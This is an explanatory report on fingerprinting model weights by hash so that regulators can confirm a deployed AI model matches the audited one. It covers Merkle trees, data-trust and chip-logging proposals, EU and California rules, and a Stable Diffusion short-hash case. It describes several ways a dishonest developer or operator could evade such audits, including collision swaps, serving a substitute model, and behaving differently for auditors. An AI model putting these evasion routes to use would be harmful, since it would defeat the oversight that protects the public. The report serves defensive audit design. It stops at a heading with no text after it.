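# Fingerprints of model weights: checking by hash that a deployed model is the audited one

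## What a weight fingerprint is and what it has to withstand

A weight fingerprint is a short code computed from the stored weights of a neural network. If two sets of weights produce the same code, there is good reason to think they are identical. The technique comes from software distribution, where publishers have posted such codes beside their downloads for decades. In AI oversight, its purpose is to check whether the model in service is still the one that an auditor tested.

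### Weights, files and digests

A neural network is, in effect, a very large arithmetic formula, and its weights are the numbers in that formula that it learned in training. The weights, the architecture (the layout of the formula) and the settings under which the model runs together determine its behaviour. Programs keep the weights in tensors, which are named arrays of numbers. A single tensor might hold a 4,096 by 4,096 table for one layer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment. Developers usually save many checkpoints during training, and for an auditor, two checkpoints from the same training run are two different models. A checkpoint with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes.

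A hash function is a public procedure that turns a string of bytes of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always produces the same digest, according to MITRE's *CWE-328*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. A small change to the input produces a very different digest. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but capitalising the h, which flips one bit, produces a digest that begins 185f8db3. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes this behaviour in its glossary entry *message digest* and gives "digital fingerprint" as a synonym. A weight fingerprint is a full or shortened digest that identifies a set of weights.

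Comparing digests therefore shows only whether the weights match, not how much they differ. Retraining half the network and changing the last bit of one weight both produce a digest unrelated to the old one, and nobody can tell from the digests which happened.

Researchers also use "fingerprint" to mean a statistical summary meant to survive changes to a model so that its ancestry can be traced. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in 2026, compares the architecture data and learned weights of two models and scores their common origin from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.70. In Cisco's own test, it identified every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised copy as a relative of its original. (Fine-tuning is further training on new data; quantisation is storing the weights with fewer bits per number.) Behavioural fingerprints are based on a model's outputs instead. Cisco (2026) applied one such method,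 VAIL, alongside the kit in a study of models from NVIDIA and Alibaba. Tolerance of changes is useful in a dispute over who copied whose model, but it makes these fingerprints unsuitable for an audit. A regulator needs to know if an operator has fine-tuned away the audited model's refusals, and the altered model would still be a close relative of the original.

### The audit scenario

Suppose a developer trains a model and submits a checkpoint to an auditor. The auditor tests the checkpoint, computes its digest and records it as the reference digest. An operator, which may be the developer or a customer, then puts a model into service. Months later, a regulator obtains a digest of the weights in service and compares it with the reference digest.

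If the digests differ, something has changed, though the reason may be harmless. The operator may have quantised the weights to fit them on cheaper chips, or the developer may have shipped a corrected checkpoint. An honest operator may not even know about the change. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), companies that download open models rarely record how they alter them, so they have little means of confirming what they run. With a recorded digest, such a company could at least tell that its copy is no longer the original.

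The arrangement appeals to developers because the regulator can do the comparison without holding the weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing language-model services, relies on the same feature. It has the provider publish a hash commitment to its reference model at deployment. This digest ties the provider to one model while keeping the weights confidential.

### Trusted and untrusted channels

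The checkpoint can travel by any route, even an untrusted channel where an attacker could alter it, such as a public download site, a file-sharing network or a hard disk in the post. The recipient hashes the file that arrives, and if anyone has tampered with it on the way, its digest will not match the reference digest. The reference digest itself must come through a trusted channel, where an attacker cannot alter it. Hashing is appealing in practice mostly because 32 bytes are much easier to protect than 140 gigabytes.

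People often get this wrong by sending the digest along with the file. On 20 February 2016 an intruder broke into the website of Linux Mint, a free operating system, and changed the download links to point to a copy with a backdoor. According to gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* (2016), the intruder also changed the checksum on the site (a digest used to check a file), so the doctored copy passed the check. Linux Mint was using MD5, an old and broken hash function, but a better one would not have helped. Micah Lee pointed out at the time, in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*, that anyone who can change the link can also change the checksum next to it, even a SHA-256 one. The project did keep a digitally signed list of SHA-256 digests on its mirror sites, but its download page did not mention the signatures.

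CERT/CC's *Verification of Downloaded Software* (2001), an advisory from the computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had already warned that an intruder could replace both the software and its checksums, and that a checksum alone does not show who generated it or when. CERT/CC recommended digital signatures and, where a publisher offers none, comparing the checksums on several independent sites.

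In the audit scenario, the regulator would make the equivalent mistake by accepting both the checkpoint and the reference digest from the operator. A match would then show only that the operator's digest belongs to the operator's checkpoint, which may not be the audited one. The auditor has to compute the reference digest from the exact bytes it tested, and the regulator has to get that digest either directly from the auditor or with the auditor's signature.

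### Preimages, second preimages and collisions

There are far more possible checkpoints than there are 32-byte digests, so different checkpoints with the same digest must exist. Hashing is useful because nobody knows a practical way to find such checkpoints. NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three properties that an approved hash function should have, and in an audit each protects against a different attacker.

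*Preimage resistance* means that, given a randomly chosen digest, it is infeasible to find an input that hashes to it. The attacker, who has only the digest, could be a competitor who reads it in a public register and hopes to recover the weights, or an operator who never received the audited checkpoint and wants any file that will pass inspection. The competitor has the harder task because it needs a working model, while the operator could fool a careless inspector with junk bytes that have the right digest. Preimage resistance does not stop people from testing guesses. In MITRE's example, an attacker may be able to recover short passwords from their plain digests by using a table of digests prepared in advance, even when the hash function belongs to the SHA-2 family, as SHA-256 does. Billions of unpublished weights are beyond guessing, but if the model is openly available, anyone can hash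 the public file and learn from a match which model the register refers to.

*Second-preimage resistance* is the difficulty of finding a second preimage, which NIST's *Second preimage* defines as a message that differs from a given message and has the same digest. The most obvious attacker is the operator, who holds the audited checkpoint and may want to run different weights under its digest. Anyone who handles the file on an untrusted channel could attempt the same substitution. The attack is hard because these attackers did not influence the audited checkpoint and must match its fixed digest.

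*Collision resistance* means that it is infeasible to find any two different inputs with the same digest. In MITRE's description, the attacker may choose all the inputs. Only the developer can do this, because the developer settles on a checkpoint before the auditor sees it. A developer who could find collisions would prepare a harmless checkpoint and a harmful one with the same digest, submit the harmless one for testing and deliver the other to the operator. The regulator would see matching digests and miss the swap, even though the auditor had made no mistake. Such a developer would also have many variants to try, since changing the last bits of a few weights produces a new file but practically the same model.

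The security an audit scheme needs from its hash function therefore depends on who might cheat. If the developer is honest and only the operator or the channel is untrusted, second-preimage resistance is enough. If the developer might cheat, the scheme needs collision resistance, which is harder to get. NIST puts its strength at half the length of the digest, so it is the first property to fail when somebody shortens a digest to save space.

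No one has proved that SHA-256 has any of these properties. Cryptographers rely on it because years of attacks have failed to break it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated the general rule that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They did so in December 2026, when they announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and did not mention hash functions, so the announcement is not evidence against SHA-256.

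### Merkle trees

If a whole checkpoint has only one digest, checking any part of the file means reading all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the file in blocks, then hashing the digests together until one remains. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates, describes a version that works as follows for four blocks.

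Call the blocks d0, d1, d2 and d3. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining strings end to end. Each block gets a digest of its own, with a zero byte (0x00) placed in front of the block before hashing:

L0 = H(0x00 ‖ d0), L1 = H(0x00 ‖ d1), L2 = H(0x00 ‖ d2), L3 = H(0x00 ‖ d3)

Neighbouring digests then go through the hash function in pairs, this time behind a byte of value one (0x01), and so do the two results:

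N01 = H(0x01 ‖ L0 ‖ L1), N23 = H(0x01 ‖ L2 ‖ L3)

root = H(0x01 ‖ N01 ‖ N23)

The root commits to every block. Any change to d2 changes L2, which changes N23, which changes the root. Suppose the auditor recorded the root as the reference digest and the regulator wants to inspect d2 alone. The operator hands over d2 with L3 and N01. The regulator computes L2 from d2, N23 from L2 and L3, and the root from N01 and N23, and compares that root with the one on record. The other three blocks stay with the operator. For a 140-gigabyte checkpoint in one-megabyte blocks, the operator would have to supply at most 18 digests with each block, totaling less than 600 bytes.

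Without the extra bytes at the front, the tree is insecure because an attacker could present a file of only two blocks, L0 ‖ L1 and L2 ‖ L3. Hashing those blocks would give N01 and N23, and so the same root as the genuine file. Laurie and colleagues hash blocks and inner nodes differently to provide second-preimage resistance.

Spot checks can miss small changes. Fine-tuning that touches every tensor would show up in almost any block, but if an operator had altered only one block out of 140,000, a random sample of 100 would find it less than once in a thousand attempts. Only recomputing the whole root would be certain to find it. The operator must also be unable to predict which blocks will be checked. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking that a provider trained a model as it claims, draws its sample only after the provider has posted its commitments, and can use a public random value that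 did not exist before then.

A Merkle root differs from the plain SHA-256 digest of the same file, and it changes with the block size. The auditor and the regulator must agree on the entire procedure, including details such as block size, or an honest operator will fail the comparison.

### Where a comparison can go wrong

A hash function works on bytes, so the digest depends on the order and format in which a program writes the weights. If two programs write the same tensors in a different order, or one of them adds a line of descriptive text, the digests will differ although the model is the same. The regulator then gets a false alarm, and after enough of these, an operator can dismiss a real mismatch as another false alarm.

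If different weights share a digest, the regulator can accept a model that nobody audited. Weights can share a digest because the hash function is broken, because the digest is so short that searching for a match is practical, or because the procedure leaves part of the file out of the hash.

A matching hash does not prove that the hashed weights are the ones that run. The operator could keep the audited checkpoint on disk, hash it whenever the regulator asks, and serve customers a different model. It could also skip the hashing and repeat the reference digest, which is not secret. Much therefore depends on who computes the later digest. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a framework for auditing fine-tuning and inference on a cloud provider's machines. It contrasts this setting with ordinary storage audits, in which clients hash their data before uploading it and can trust the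 result. In the framework, the provider computes the digests during training, so the checks lead back to a few fixed points. One of these is a digest of the base model, which the provider must publish before it signs any fine-tuning contract, and so before it could know which client to cheat.

Even a correct digest covers only part of what the customer gets. *CertClaim* (2026), a method for testing the claims of coding services, assumes a provider that controls the weights, system prompts, sampling configuration and numerical format. If dishonest, that provider may serve a substitute model in some or all sessions and adapt its behavior to the auditor. Hashing a file cannot rule this out. The regulator also needs a link between the file and the running server, such as attestation, in which hardware signs a report of the software it started with.

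## Proposals for regulators: a hash lodged with the data centre or recorded by the chip

To link the audited file to the running server, a regulator needs a person or device at the server that the operator does not control. One 2023 proposal relied on the company that rents out the machines, and another relied on the chips inside them.

### The public data trust

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) is mainly about who profits from training data. It proposes a public data trust, a national body that would scrape the internet, hold the data on the public's behalf and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. A developer that joined would commit, for example by contract, to train only on the trust's data. The trust would then have to check that the developer had used this data and no other, and that the model the developer deployed was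 the one the trust had verified.

For the first check, the trust would plant secret pairs of inputs and answers in the data and test whether the trained model had learned them. For the second, the developer would hand over encrypted checkpoints from the training run, with a record of the data used between each checkpoint and the next. The trust would repeat the training between some neighbouring checkpoints and see whether the results were close to the reported weights. This method, known as proof-of-learning, leaves the trust holding the final weights, so it can compute a digest of weights that it has examined itself. However, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had found a way of choosing which checkpoints to repeat that had a formal security guarantee. If the developer has faked the training history, the digest of the final weights will identify the wrong model.

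The third check uses a hash. A developer could train a model on the trust's data, pass the first two checks, secretly train the model further on data it had scraped, and deploy the result. To prevent this, the trust would send a hash of the verified weights to the developer's compute provider, the company whose machines the developer rents. When the developer set up its service there, the provider would hash the weights it received and compare the two hashes. If they differed, the provider would refuse to deploy the model and notify the trust, which would start regulatory action.

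This arrangement avoids the Linux Mint mistake, since the reference digest goes straight from the examiner to the party that makes the comparison. It also stops a substitute model before anyone uses it. But the comparison happens when the developer sets up the service, and if the developer could load new weights onto the rented machines afterwards, the check would have to be repeated each time. The proposal does not specify how to turn the weights into bytes, and it makes no allowance for honest quantisation.

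The scheme assumes that the compute provider is a trusted third party. Chan and colleagues therefore concede that it does not work if the developer deploys the model on its own hardware, because the trust would then be sending the digest to the company under suspicion and asking it to report itself.

Chan and colleagues' fallback is to compare outputs. The trust still has the verified weights, so it can give the same secret inputs to its own copy and to the deployed model. For each input, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the trust would check that the logarithms of these probabilities agree within a set tolerance. Chan and colleagues recommend inputs unlike the training data, because there is some evidence that different models differ most visibly on such inputs.

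An output check of this kind is weaker than a hash comparison because any tolerance wide enough to accept unaltered copies may also accept a lightly altered model. Developers may also add noise or watermarks to their outputs to make the model harder to copy. Chan and colleagues suggest asking developers to disclose these methods and do not consider that too onerous. However, disclosure gives the developer some say over which differences count as innocent.

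Even the output check requires somebody other than the developer to hold the final weights. A digest is not enough, because nobody can run a model from it. If nobody else holds the weights, Chan and colleagues see "little the data trust can do" to verify the deployed model, and they list this as a limitation of their proposal. Developers have commercial reasons to keep their weights to themselves, so the trust could try to reassure them by verifying the model secretly in-house or by using outside verifiers legally bound to secrecy.

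### Hashes recorded by the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes putting the trusted component inside the chips, to cover developers that own their hardware. (Chinchilla is a language model from Google's DeepMind.) The proposal aims to let governments check that companies, or other governments, obey agreed rules on large training runs. A rule might limit the computing power used to train a model, or the model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Shavit cites as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries with nuclear power are not making weapons. Because the proposal concerns training, its hashes capture moments in a training run rather than a finished model.

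A large network does not fit into the memory of one chip, so developers split the weights into shards and give each chip one. A shard consists of millions or billions of numbers and changes with every training step. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly freeze the chip and take a snapshot of its shard. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot. The chip would send the snapshot to the ordinary processor beside it, which would save it in storage that the developer controls. The firmware would also hash the shard with a publicly agreed hash function.

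The developer keeps the shard but must not be able to alter its hash. Shavit offers two ways to ensure this. The firmware can write the hash to permanent memory on the chip that nothing else can write to, which suits data centres cut off from the internet. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash with its private key, send it to a server that the inspector trusts, and wait for the server's acknowledgement before resuming work. Either way, the chip must not run firmware that the chipmaker has not signed, and the chipmaker must sign only firmware that keeps the log. NVIDIA had already used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips.

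An inspector can learn very little from the hash of one shard. Even the shard itself would not reveal the rest of the network or how many other shards there are. The developer therefore has to keep a training transcript containing the settings of the run (including the seed for its random numbers), the training data in order, and checkpoints saved along the way. For each hash that a chip has logged, the developer reports the matching transcript, at first only in hashed form. The developer discloses the contents later, inside a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside, so the inspector can have programs run on the data without seeing it.

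The inspection starts with the hardware. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips or have them brought to a neutral site. They confirm each serial number, read out the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering. The comparisons that follow combine exact and approximate matching:

1. The shard that the developer kept must have the same hash as the one the chip logged. This match is exact.
2. The transcript that the developer supplies in the trusted cluster must match the hashes it reported earlier. This match is also exact.
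3. The cluster repeats some stretches of the training between reported checkpoints, as in proof-of-learning. Here the inspector accepts a small difference, because hardware noise makes even an honest repetition drift.
4. The training described in the transcript must lead to weights that contain the logged shard.

If the transcript passes, the cluster checks it against the agreed rules, for instance by adding up the computing power used or testing the final model on a benchmark. The hashes stop the developer from changing its account of a run once it knows what the inspector is looking for, but they cannot show whether the run was permissible.

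Inspectors do not need to examine every chip, since one incriminating snapshot is enough. Suppose a company owns 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and secretly carries out a training run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. By Shavit's estimate the run takes about 3,640 chip-days, so spread over 30 days it occupies about 121 chips. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, its chance of taking at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30), or about 95%. The probability q that a randomly chosen chip exposes the run is therefore

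q = (121 / 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.00115

To have a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, the inspectors must examine s chips, where

s = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 2,000

They would have to do this every 30 days, which comes to about 24,300 chips a year. Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more of the chips. Shavit estimates that the figure for the same owner would be 771 chips a year for a run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations, some 30 times the size of GPT-3's. Shavit also estimates that about 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year, would be enough to catch runs of that size anywhere in the world, assuming there are ten million chips three times as fast as the H100. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

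The weakest part of the scheme is the transcript. A developer could claim, for example, that a logged shard was only the random starting state of an untrained network. To prevent this, Shavit would require developers to generate the starting weights from a short seed, using a known procedure that the inspector can repeat. As a more general defence, the chip could log a hash of the settings and the training data before the run begins. The developer does not yet know which weights the later snapshots will record, so it cannot prepare a false transcript that ends at them. This defence is hard to extend to online reinforcement learning, where the training data does not exist in advance. Researchers had already broken the original proof-of-learning method with faked transcripts, and Shavit's problem is harder because the developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a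 forgery than on the training run. Shavit left a provably secure protocol to future work.

The hardware has gaps too. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these from neural network training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only those the developer let the inspector monitor. Attackers with unlimited physical access can also defeat a chip's security features, so the inspectors look for physical damage. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary features.

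The part of the paper most relevant to deployed models is a footnote, in which Shavit suggests that firmware could also take snapshots of the weights a chip holds in memory while a model is answering users, for an inspector to verify later in a similar way. The paper does not work out the details, but this should be easier than checking a training run, since the weights of a model in service normally stay fixed and the inspector would have no training to repeat. Each chip hashes only its own shard, in the form held in memory, so a single digest of the audited checkpoint would not be enough. The auditor would need either the checkpoint itself or digests of shards cut in the same way. The check would also miss copies on unmonitored hardware, and Shavit acknowledges that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer graphics cards.

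### What the law requires

Both proposals assume an authority that can demand a digest. That power matters more if outside testing becomes compulsory, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed for the most advanced models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A mandatory test protects the public only if the developer keeps serving the model that passed it. The European Union and California already have rules on documenting advanced models, but these mostly identify a model by descriptive details such as name, version or release date.

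The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, including the release date, the licence and "the architecture and number of parameters" (parameters are, in essence, the weights). The list does not include a hash or a version number. A provider could retrain every weight and still truthfully report the same architecture and number of parameters.

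The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some systems for law enforcement and border control. The documentation list in the European Commission's *Annex IV* text requires the provider's name, "the version of the system reflecting its relation to previous versions", and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Unless a report includes a digest of the weights, only the version label connects the test to a particular set of weights. Providers must also enter most high-risk systems in a public register. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the entry must give the "trade name and any additional unambiguous reference allowing the identification and traceability" of the system. A digest of the weights could serve as such a reference, but the annex does not require one.

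The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), a voluntary code that helps providers comply with the AI Act, mentions a hash in its model documentation form. The form has a field called "Model authenticity" for evidence of where the model comes from and whether it is genuine. Its example of such evidence is "a secure hash if binaries are distributed" or, for a model offered as a service, "the URL endpoint". The field applies only "where available", so a provider with no such evidence can presumably leave it empty. In the code's *Transparency Chapter*, which contains the form, signatories commit to documenting everything the form covers and to keeping old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

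This is the closest thing to a weight fingerprint in these European texts, but it falls well short of an audit check. The form doesn't specify a hash function or which files to hash, and the provider, not an auditor, supplies the digest. Providers disclose the field only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. Companies that build products on the model would have the most everyday use for a reference digest, but they are not meant to receive it.

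The form is least useful for hosted models, because the provider can replace the model behind a URL endpoint (the web address to which customers send requests) without changing the address. The hash applies to models whose files the provider distributes, but the code exempts most models under free and open-source licences from these documentation measures, unless they are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Many of the models that anyone can download and hash therefore fall outside the commitment.

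For models with systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the same code also commits signatories to having independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signatories also report to the AI Office, describing the model versions on the market and how their risks differ. The chapter does not require a digest of the version the evaluators tested. After a model's release, signatories also give outside evaluators access to it, but they may do so through an online interface or on their own hardware. An evaluator who works only through an online interface does not hold the weights and so cannot compute a reference digest. The regulator then faces the problem that Chan and colleagues could not resolve, in which only the developer has the weights.

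*California Senate Bill 53*, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires even less identification. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or "substantially modified" model. The report must include the release date, supported languages, types of output and intended uses. It need not include a digest, model name or version number, though a developer is unlikely to leave out the name. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

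These large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, so smaller changes to the weights can reach users without a new report. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". An unauthorised modification that leads to death or injury counts as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to the state.

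## A short hash that failed: the Stable Diffusion web UI

The EU's documentation form calls for a secure hash but doesn't specify the hash function or which files to hash. Users of the Stable Diffusion web UI ran into trouble when they compared hashes under similarly loose rules. The web UI is a free program for running Stable Diffusion, a family of models that turn text into pictures, on a home computer. A developer known as AUTOMATIC1111 released it in August 2022, and by July 2024 it had 136,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

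Hobbyists share their own versions of these models, and a user may collect dozens of checkpoints. Anyone can rename a file, so the program put a short hash in square brackets after each name in its menu. It could also write the hash into the data attached to each picture, along with the other settings, so that other people could find the right model and recreate the picture. AUTOMATIC1111, who signs code changes as AUTOMATIC, later did the same for LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust a model, in *calculate hashes for Lora*. After that change, a user could paste in the settings of somebody else's picture and the program would use the hashes to look for the same add-ons on the user's disk.

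The hash was designed to help people find files, not to catch cheating, so an auditor should not judge it as a failed security control. It is still a useful case study because an audit scheme could easily repeat its mistakes.

### A hash of 65,536 bytes

The original function, `model_hash` in the file `sd_models.py`, had four steps:

1. Skip the first 1,048,576 bytes of the file.
2. Read the next 65,536 bytes.
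3. Apply SHA-256 to those bytes.
4. Keep the first 8 of the digest's 64 hexadecimal digits. Each digit stands for 4 bits, so the label has 32 bits.

The program probably read so little of each checkpoint to save time, though the code contains no explanation. It computed a label for every checkpoint whenever it built its list of models, and reading several gigabytes for each would have kept the user waiting.

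The old function ignored almost all of the file. One version of the image model WAI-illustrious-SDXL, for example, takes up nearly 7 gigabytes and stores each weight in two bytes. The function would read about one byte in 100,000 of that file, or at most 32,768 of its more than three billion weights.

Suppose two checkpoints, A and B, differ somewhere but have the same 65,536 bytes in that window. This could happen if B is a fine-tuned copy of A and the training left that stretch of weights alone. Write w(A) and w(B) for the bytes in the window and H for SHA-256. Then

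w(A) = w(B), and therefore H(w(A)) = H(w(B))

The first fault is in coverage, meaning which bytes go into the hash. SHA-256 received the same input for both files, so their digests agree in all 64 digits without a collision. Keeping 16 digits or the full 64 would not have separated the files, nor would a stronger hash function.

The label is also weak because it is short. Its 8 hexadecimal digits allow only about 4.3 billion labels, so two files can share one by chance even if their windows differ. This is unlikely in a personal collection, even one of a thousand files.

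If a file is no longer than 1,048,576 bytes, the function has nothing left to read and hashes an empty string, so every file that small gets the label e3b0c442, whatever it contains.

The label committed only to a window of the file, whereas a Merkle root commits to all of it. The window's position was public, so an operator could change any weights outside it and keep the same label without having to search for a hash collision.

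The old rule could also give different labels to the same weights. In a safetensors file, descriptive text comes before the weights. Adding to that text moves the weights further along the file, so the window covers different weights.

### Complaints and a new rule

In *Search models feature / all hashes*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, a user with a growing collection complained of finding "more and more models with the same checksum". The user had written a tool to help find the model that matched somebody else's prompt. The user did not list the files, so some may have been duplicates under different names. Where the files did differ, shared windows are a more likely explanation than chance, because chance matches at 32 bits would almost never produce a growing number of clashes in one person's collection. A comment in later versions of the source code describes the old function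 as "prone to collisions".

An early version of the program searched the titles in its menu for a label and, if several checkpoints matched, returned the one with the shortest title. When hashes clashed, a user who searched by hash could therefore get the wrong model without any warning.

In early 2023, AUTOMATIC switched the web UI to a SHA-256 digest of the whole file (*change hash to sha256*, commit a95f1353 in the project's GitHub repository). The menu shows the first 10 hexadecimal digits, or 40 bits, and the program keeps all 64 digits. Other software can get both the short and full forms by requesting the web UI's list of models.

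Hashing the whole file takes longer, so the program stores each digest in a text file on the same computer, along with the checkpoint's modification time. When the user loads the checkpoint again, the program reuses the stored digest unless the modification time is later. If a user replaces a checkpoint with an older file of the same name, and that file keeps its old date, the program will therefore still show the replaced checkpoint's digest. A dishonest operator could also set the date back or edit the text file.

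Users can also turn hashing off to make models load faster, an option AUTOMATIC added in *add --no-hashing*. The program then loads a new checkpoint without calculating its digest.

### One file, two labels

The new rule fixed the coverage problem but created another, because pictures all over the internet still carried the old labels. The user tintinbananas described one case in *My model hash is different from others with the identical model*, posted on the discussion page of OrangeMixs, a collection of image models. The user had downloaded a file of the model AbyssOrangeMix2 and saw the hash 0873291ac5, but posts by other people who used a file of the same name gave a87fd7da. The user's pictures also differed from theirs, even with the same prompts, and the user asked what had gone wrong.

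Nothing was wrong with the file. Another user replied that 0873291ac5 was its hash in the new format and a87fd7da its hash in the old one. The pictures differed because the prompt is only one of the settings that affect the output. When tintinbananas copied all the settings from one of the pictures, the result was identical. Other pictures still came out differently, and the user guessed that their makers had used something the attached data did not record.

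In an audit, the mismatched hash and different outputs would both have wrongly suggested that the model had been swapped. The labels' different lengths, eight digits and ten, were a small clue, but only to someone who already knew about the two rules. Neither label can be calculated from the other, because the old one depends on the bytes in the window and the new one on the whole file. Matching them requires either the file or a list that gives both labels.

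The change caused a similar false alarm inside the program. Hypernetworks are small add-on networks that users can train. While training one, the program could save the data needed to resume training in a second file, along with a hash of the hypernetwork. It would reload that data only if the hash still matched. AUTOMATIC's *change hypernets to use sha256 hashes* moved this check to the new ten-digit form. Files saved earlier contained eight-digit hashes, which could never match the new ones, so the program would ignore the saved data even though it belonged to the right hypernetwork.

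Other developers supported both rules. The search tool's developer updated it to show the old hash, the new short hash and the new full hash. *model utils*, a code file from another program, contains a function for each rule, labeled in comments as the web UI's old and new model hashes.

A comment in the web UI's code describes the ten-digit label as part of a SHA1 digest, although the program uses SHA-256. An inspector who trusted that comment would compute the wrong digest and reject a genuine file. The term "model hash" is also ambiguous. The *diffsynth.core.loader* documentation for DiffSynth-Studio, another image-generation toolkit, uses it to mean a value that determines a model's type rather than one that identifies a particular set of weights.

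### Civitai's six kinds of hash

Civitai, a website where people share image models, records several hashes for each file. Civitai's *Model versions*, part of its documentation for programmers, lists six types and gives these values for the WAI-illustrious-SDXL file mentioned above:

| Type | Hexadecimal digits | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AutoV1 | 8 | 4748A7F6 |
| CRC32 | 8 | DAEE95B7 |
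| AutoV2 | 10 | A5F58EB1C3 |
| AutoV3 | 12 | 22D8CB95B807 |
| SHA256 | 64 | begins A5F58EB1C33616 |
| BLAKE3 | 64 | begins 1A411D9B |

The page does not define AutoV1, AutoV2 or AutoV3. AutoV2 is evidently the web UI's new label, since its value is the first ten digits of the SHA-256 digest. AutoV1 has eight digits, like the old label. BLAKE3 is a newer cryptographic hash function. CRC32 detects accidental errors, such as a damaged download, but does not protect against an attacker, who can easily alter a file to give it any chosen CRC32 value.

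A user can look up an unknown file by any of the six types of hash. This helps with old pictures, because a label in either of the web UI's formats can lead to the same entry. However, the user does not specify which type of hash they are supplying. AutoV1 and CRC32 values look alike, so in principle a hash of one type could match another file's hash of a different type.

For bulk lookups, Civitai accepts only full SHA-256 digests. A program can send up to 100 to get full descriptions of the models, or up to 10,000 to get only their ID numbers. The first service returns an error for any hash that isn't 64 digits long, which excludes all the short labels. But a BLAKE3 digest normally has 64 digits too, so it would presumably pass the length test and match nothing. Because Civitai leaves unmatched digests out of its reply without a warning, a program that sent BLAKE3 digests by mistake could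 wrongly report that Civitai had no record of the files.

A record can state the type of each hash beside its value, as Civitai's entries do, so that readers don't have to infer the type from the hash's length. Civitai's *ModelHash* documents the site's service for computing all six types for a given file. An audit record would need to be more specific, since a name such as AutoV1 does not specify which bytes to hash. It should give the hash function, the bytes covered and the number of digits kept.

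### What an auditor could infer from the labels

Suppose an auditor has the tested checkpoint, and an operator uses the web UI to serve what should be the same one. If the auditor applies the same rule to both files and gets different labels, the files must be different. This holds even for the old rule, since identical files have identical windows. The weights may still be the same, because the files may differ only in their descriptive text.

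A match is weaker evidence. Under the old rule, it suggests that 65,536 bytes agree but leaves the rest of the file unchecked. Under the new rule, ten matching digits make an accidental mix-up very unlikely, which is good enough for a hobbyist sorting files. They offer less protection against an attacker who can try many variants of a checkpoint until one has the right ten digits. The program also keeps the full digest, so an auditor has no reason to rely on the short one.

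These inferences hold only if the auditor computes the labels from the files. The label on the operator's screen may come from the stored list of digests, and the label attached to a picture is ordinary text that anyone can edit. The web UI also shows the current checkpoint's ten digits at the foot of the page, with a link that searches Google for the full digest, which AUTOMATIC set up in *load hashes from cache for checkpoints that have them*. The search can help identify a file's name, but the auditor still needs a reference digest from a trusted channel.

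The program also doesn't enforce a match. If a user requests a checkpoint by name and hash and the program cannot find that combination, later versions search by name alone. If that also fails, the program prints a message and loads another checkpoint from its list. This suits a hobbyist who wants a picture, but an audit would need the program to refuse to load a checkpoint that doesn't match, as in the data trust proposal.

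Finally, the label is computed only from the checkpoint file, and the program may run different weights. Image models of this kind include a component called a VAE, which turns the network's internal result into a picture. If there was a separate VAE file beside the checkpoint, an early version of the web UI loaded its weights in place of the checkpoint's own VAE weights, without changing the label. The program also converts most weights to 16-bit numbers by default after loading them, so the numbers in memory can differ from those in the hashed file. To identify the model in use, an auditor would need a digest of every file that supplies weights, including any VAE and add-ons, and a record of the settings under which the program loaded them.

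## How short a hash can be: the NIST and IETF guidance

The web UI made its 32-bit and 40-bit labels by truncating digests, keeping only the first part of each. An auditor may also want a short fingerprint that people can print, type or read over the telephone, but needs to know how much security is lost by truncating. NIST's rules on truncation are in Dang's *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (2012), also known as SP 800-107. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has its own in *Naming Things with Hashes* (Farrell, Kutscher and colleagues, 2013), also known as RFC 6920.

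### Why collisions need twice the length

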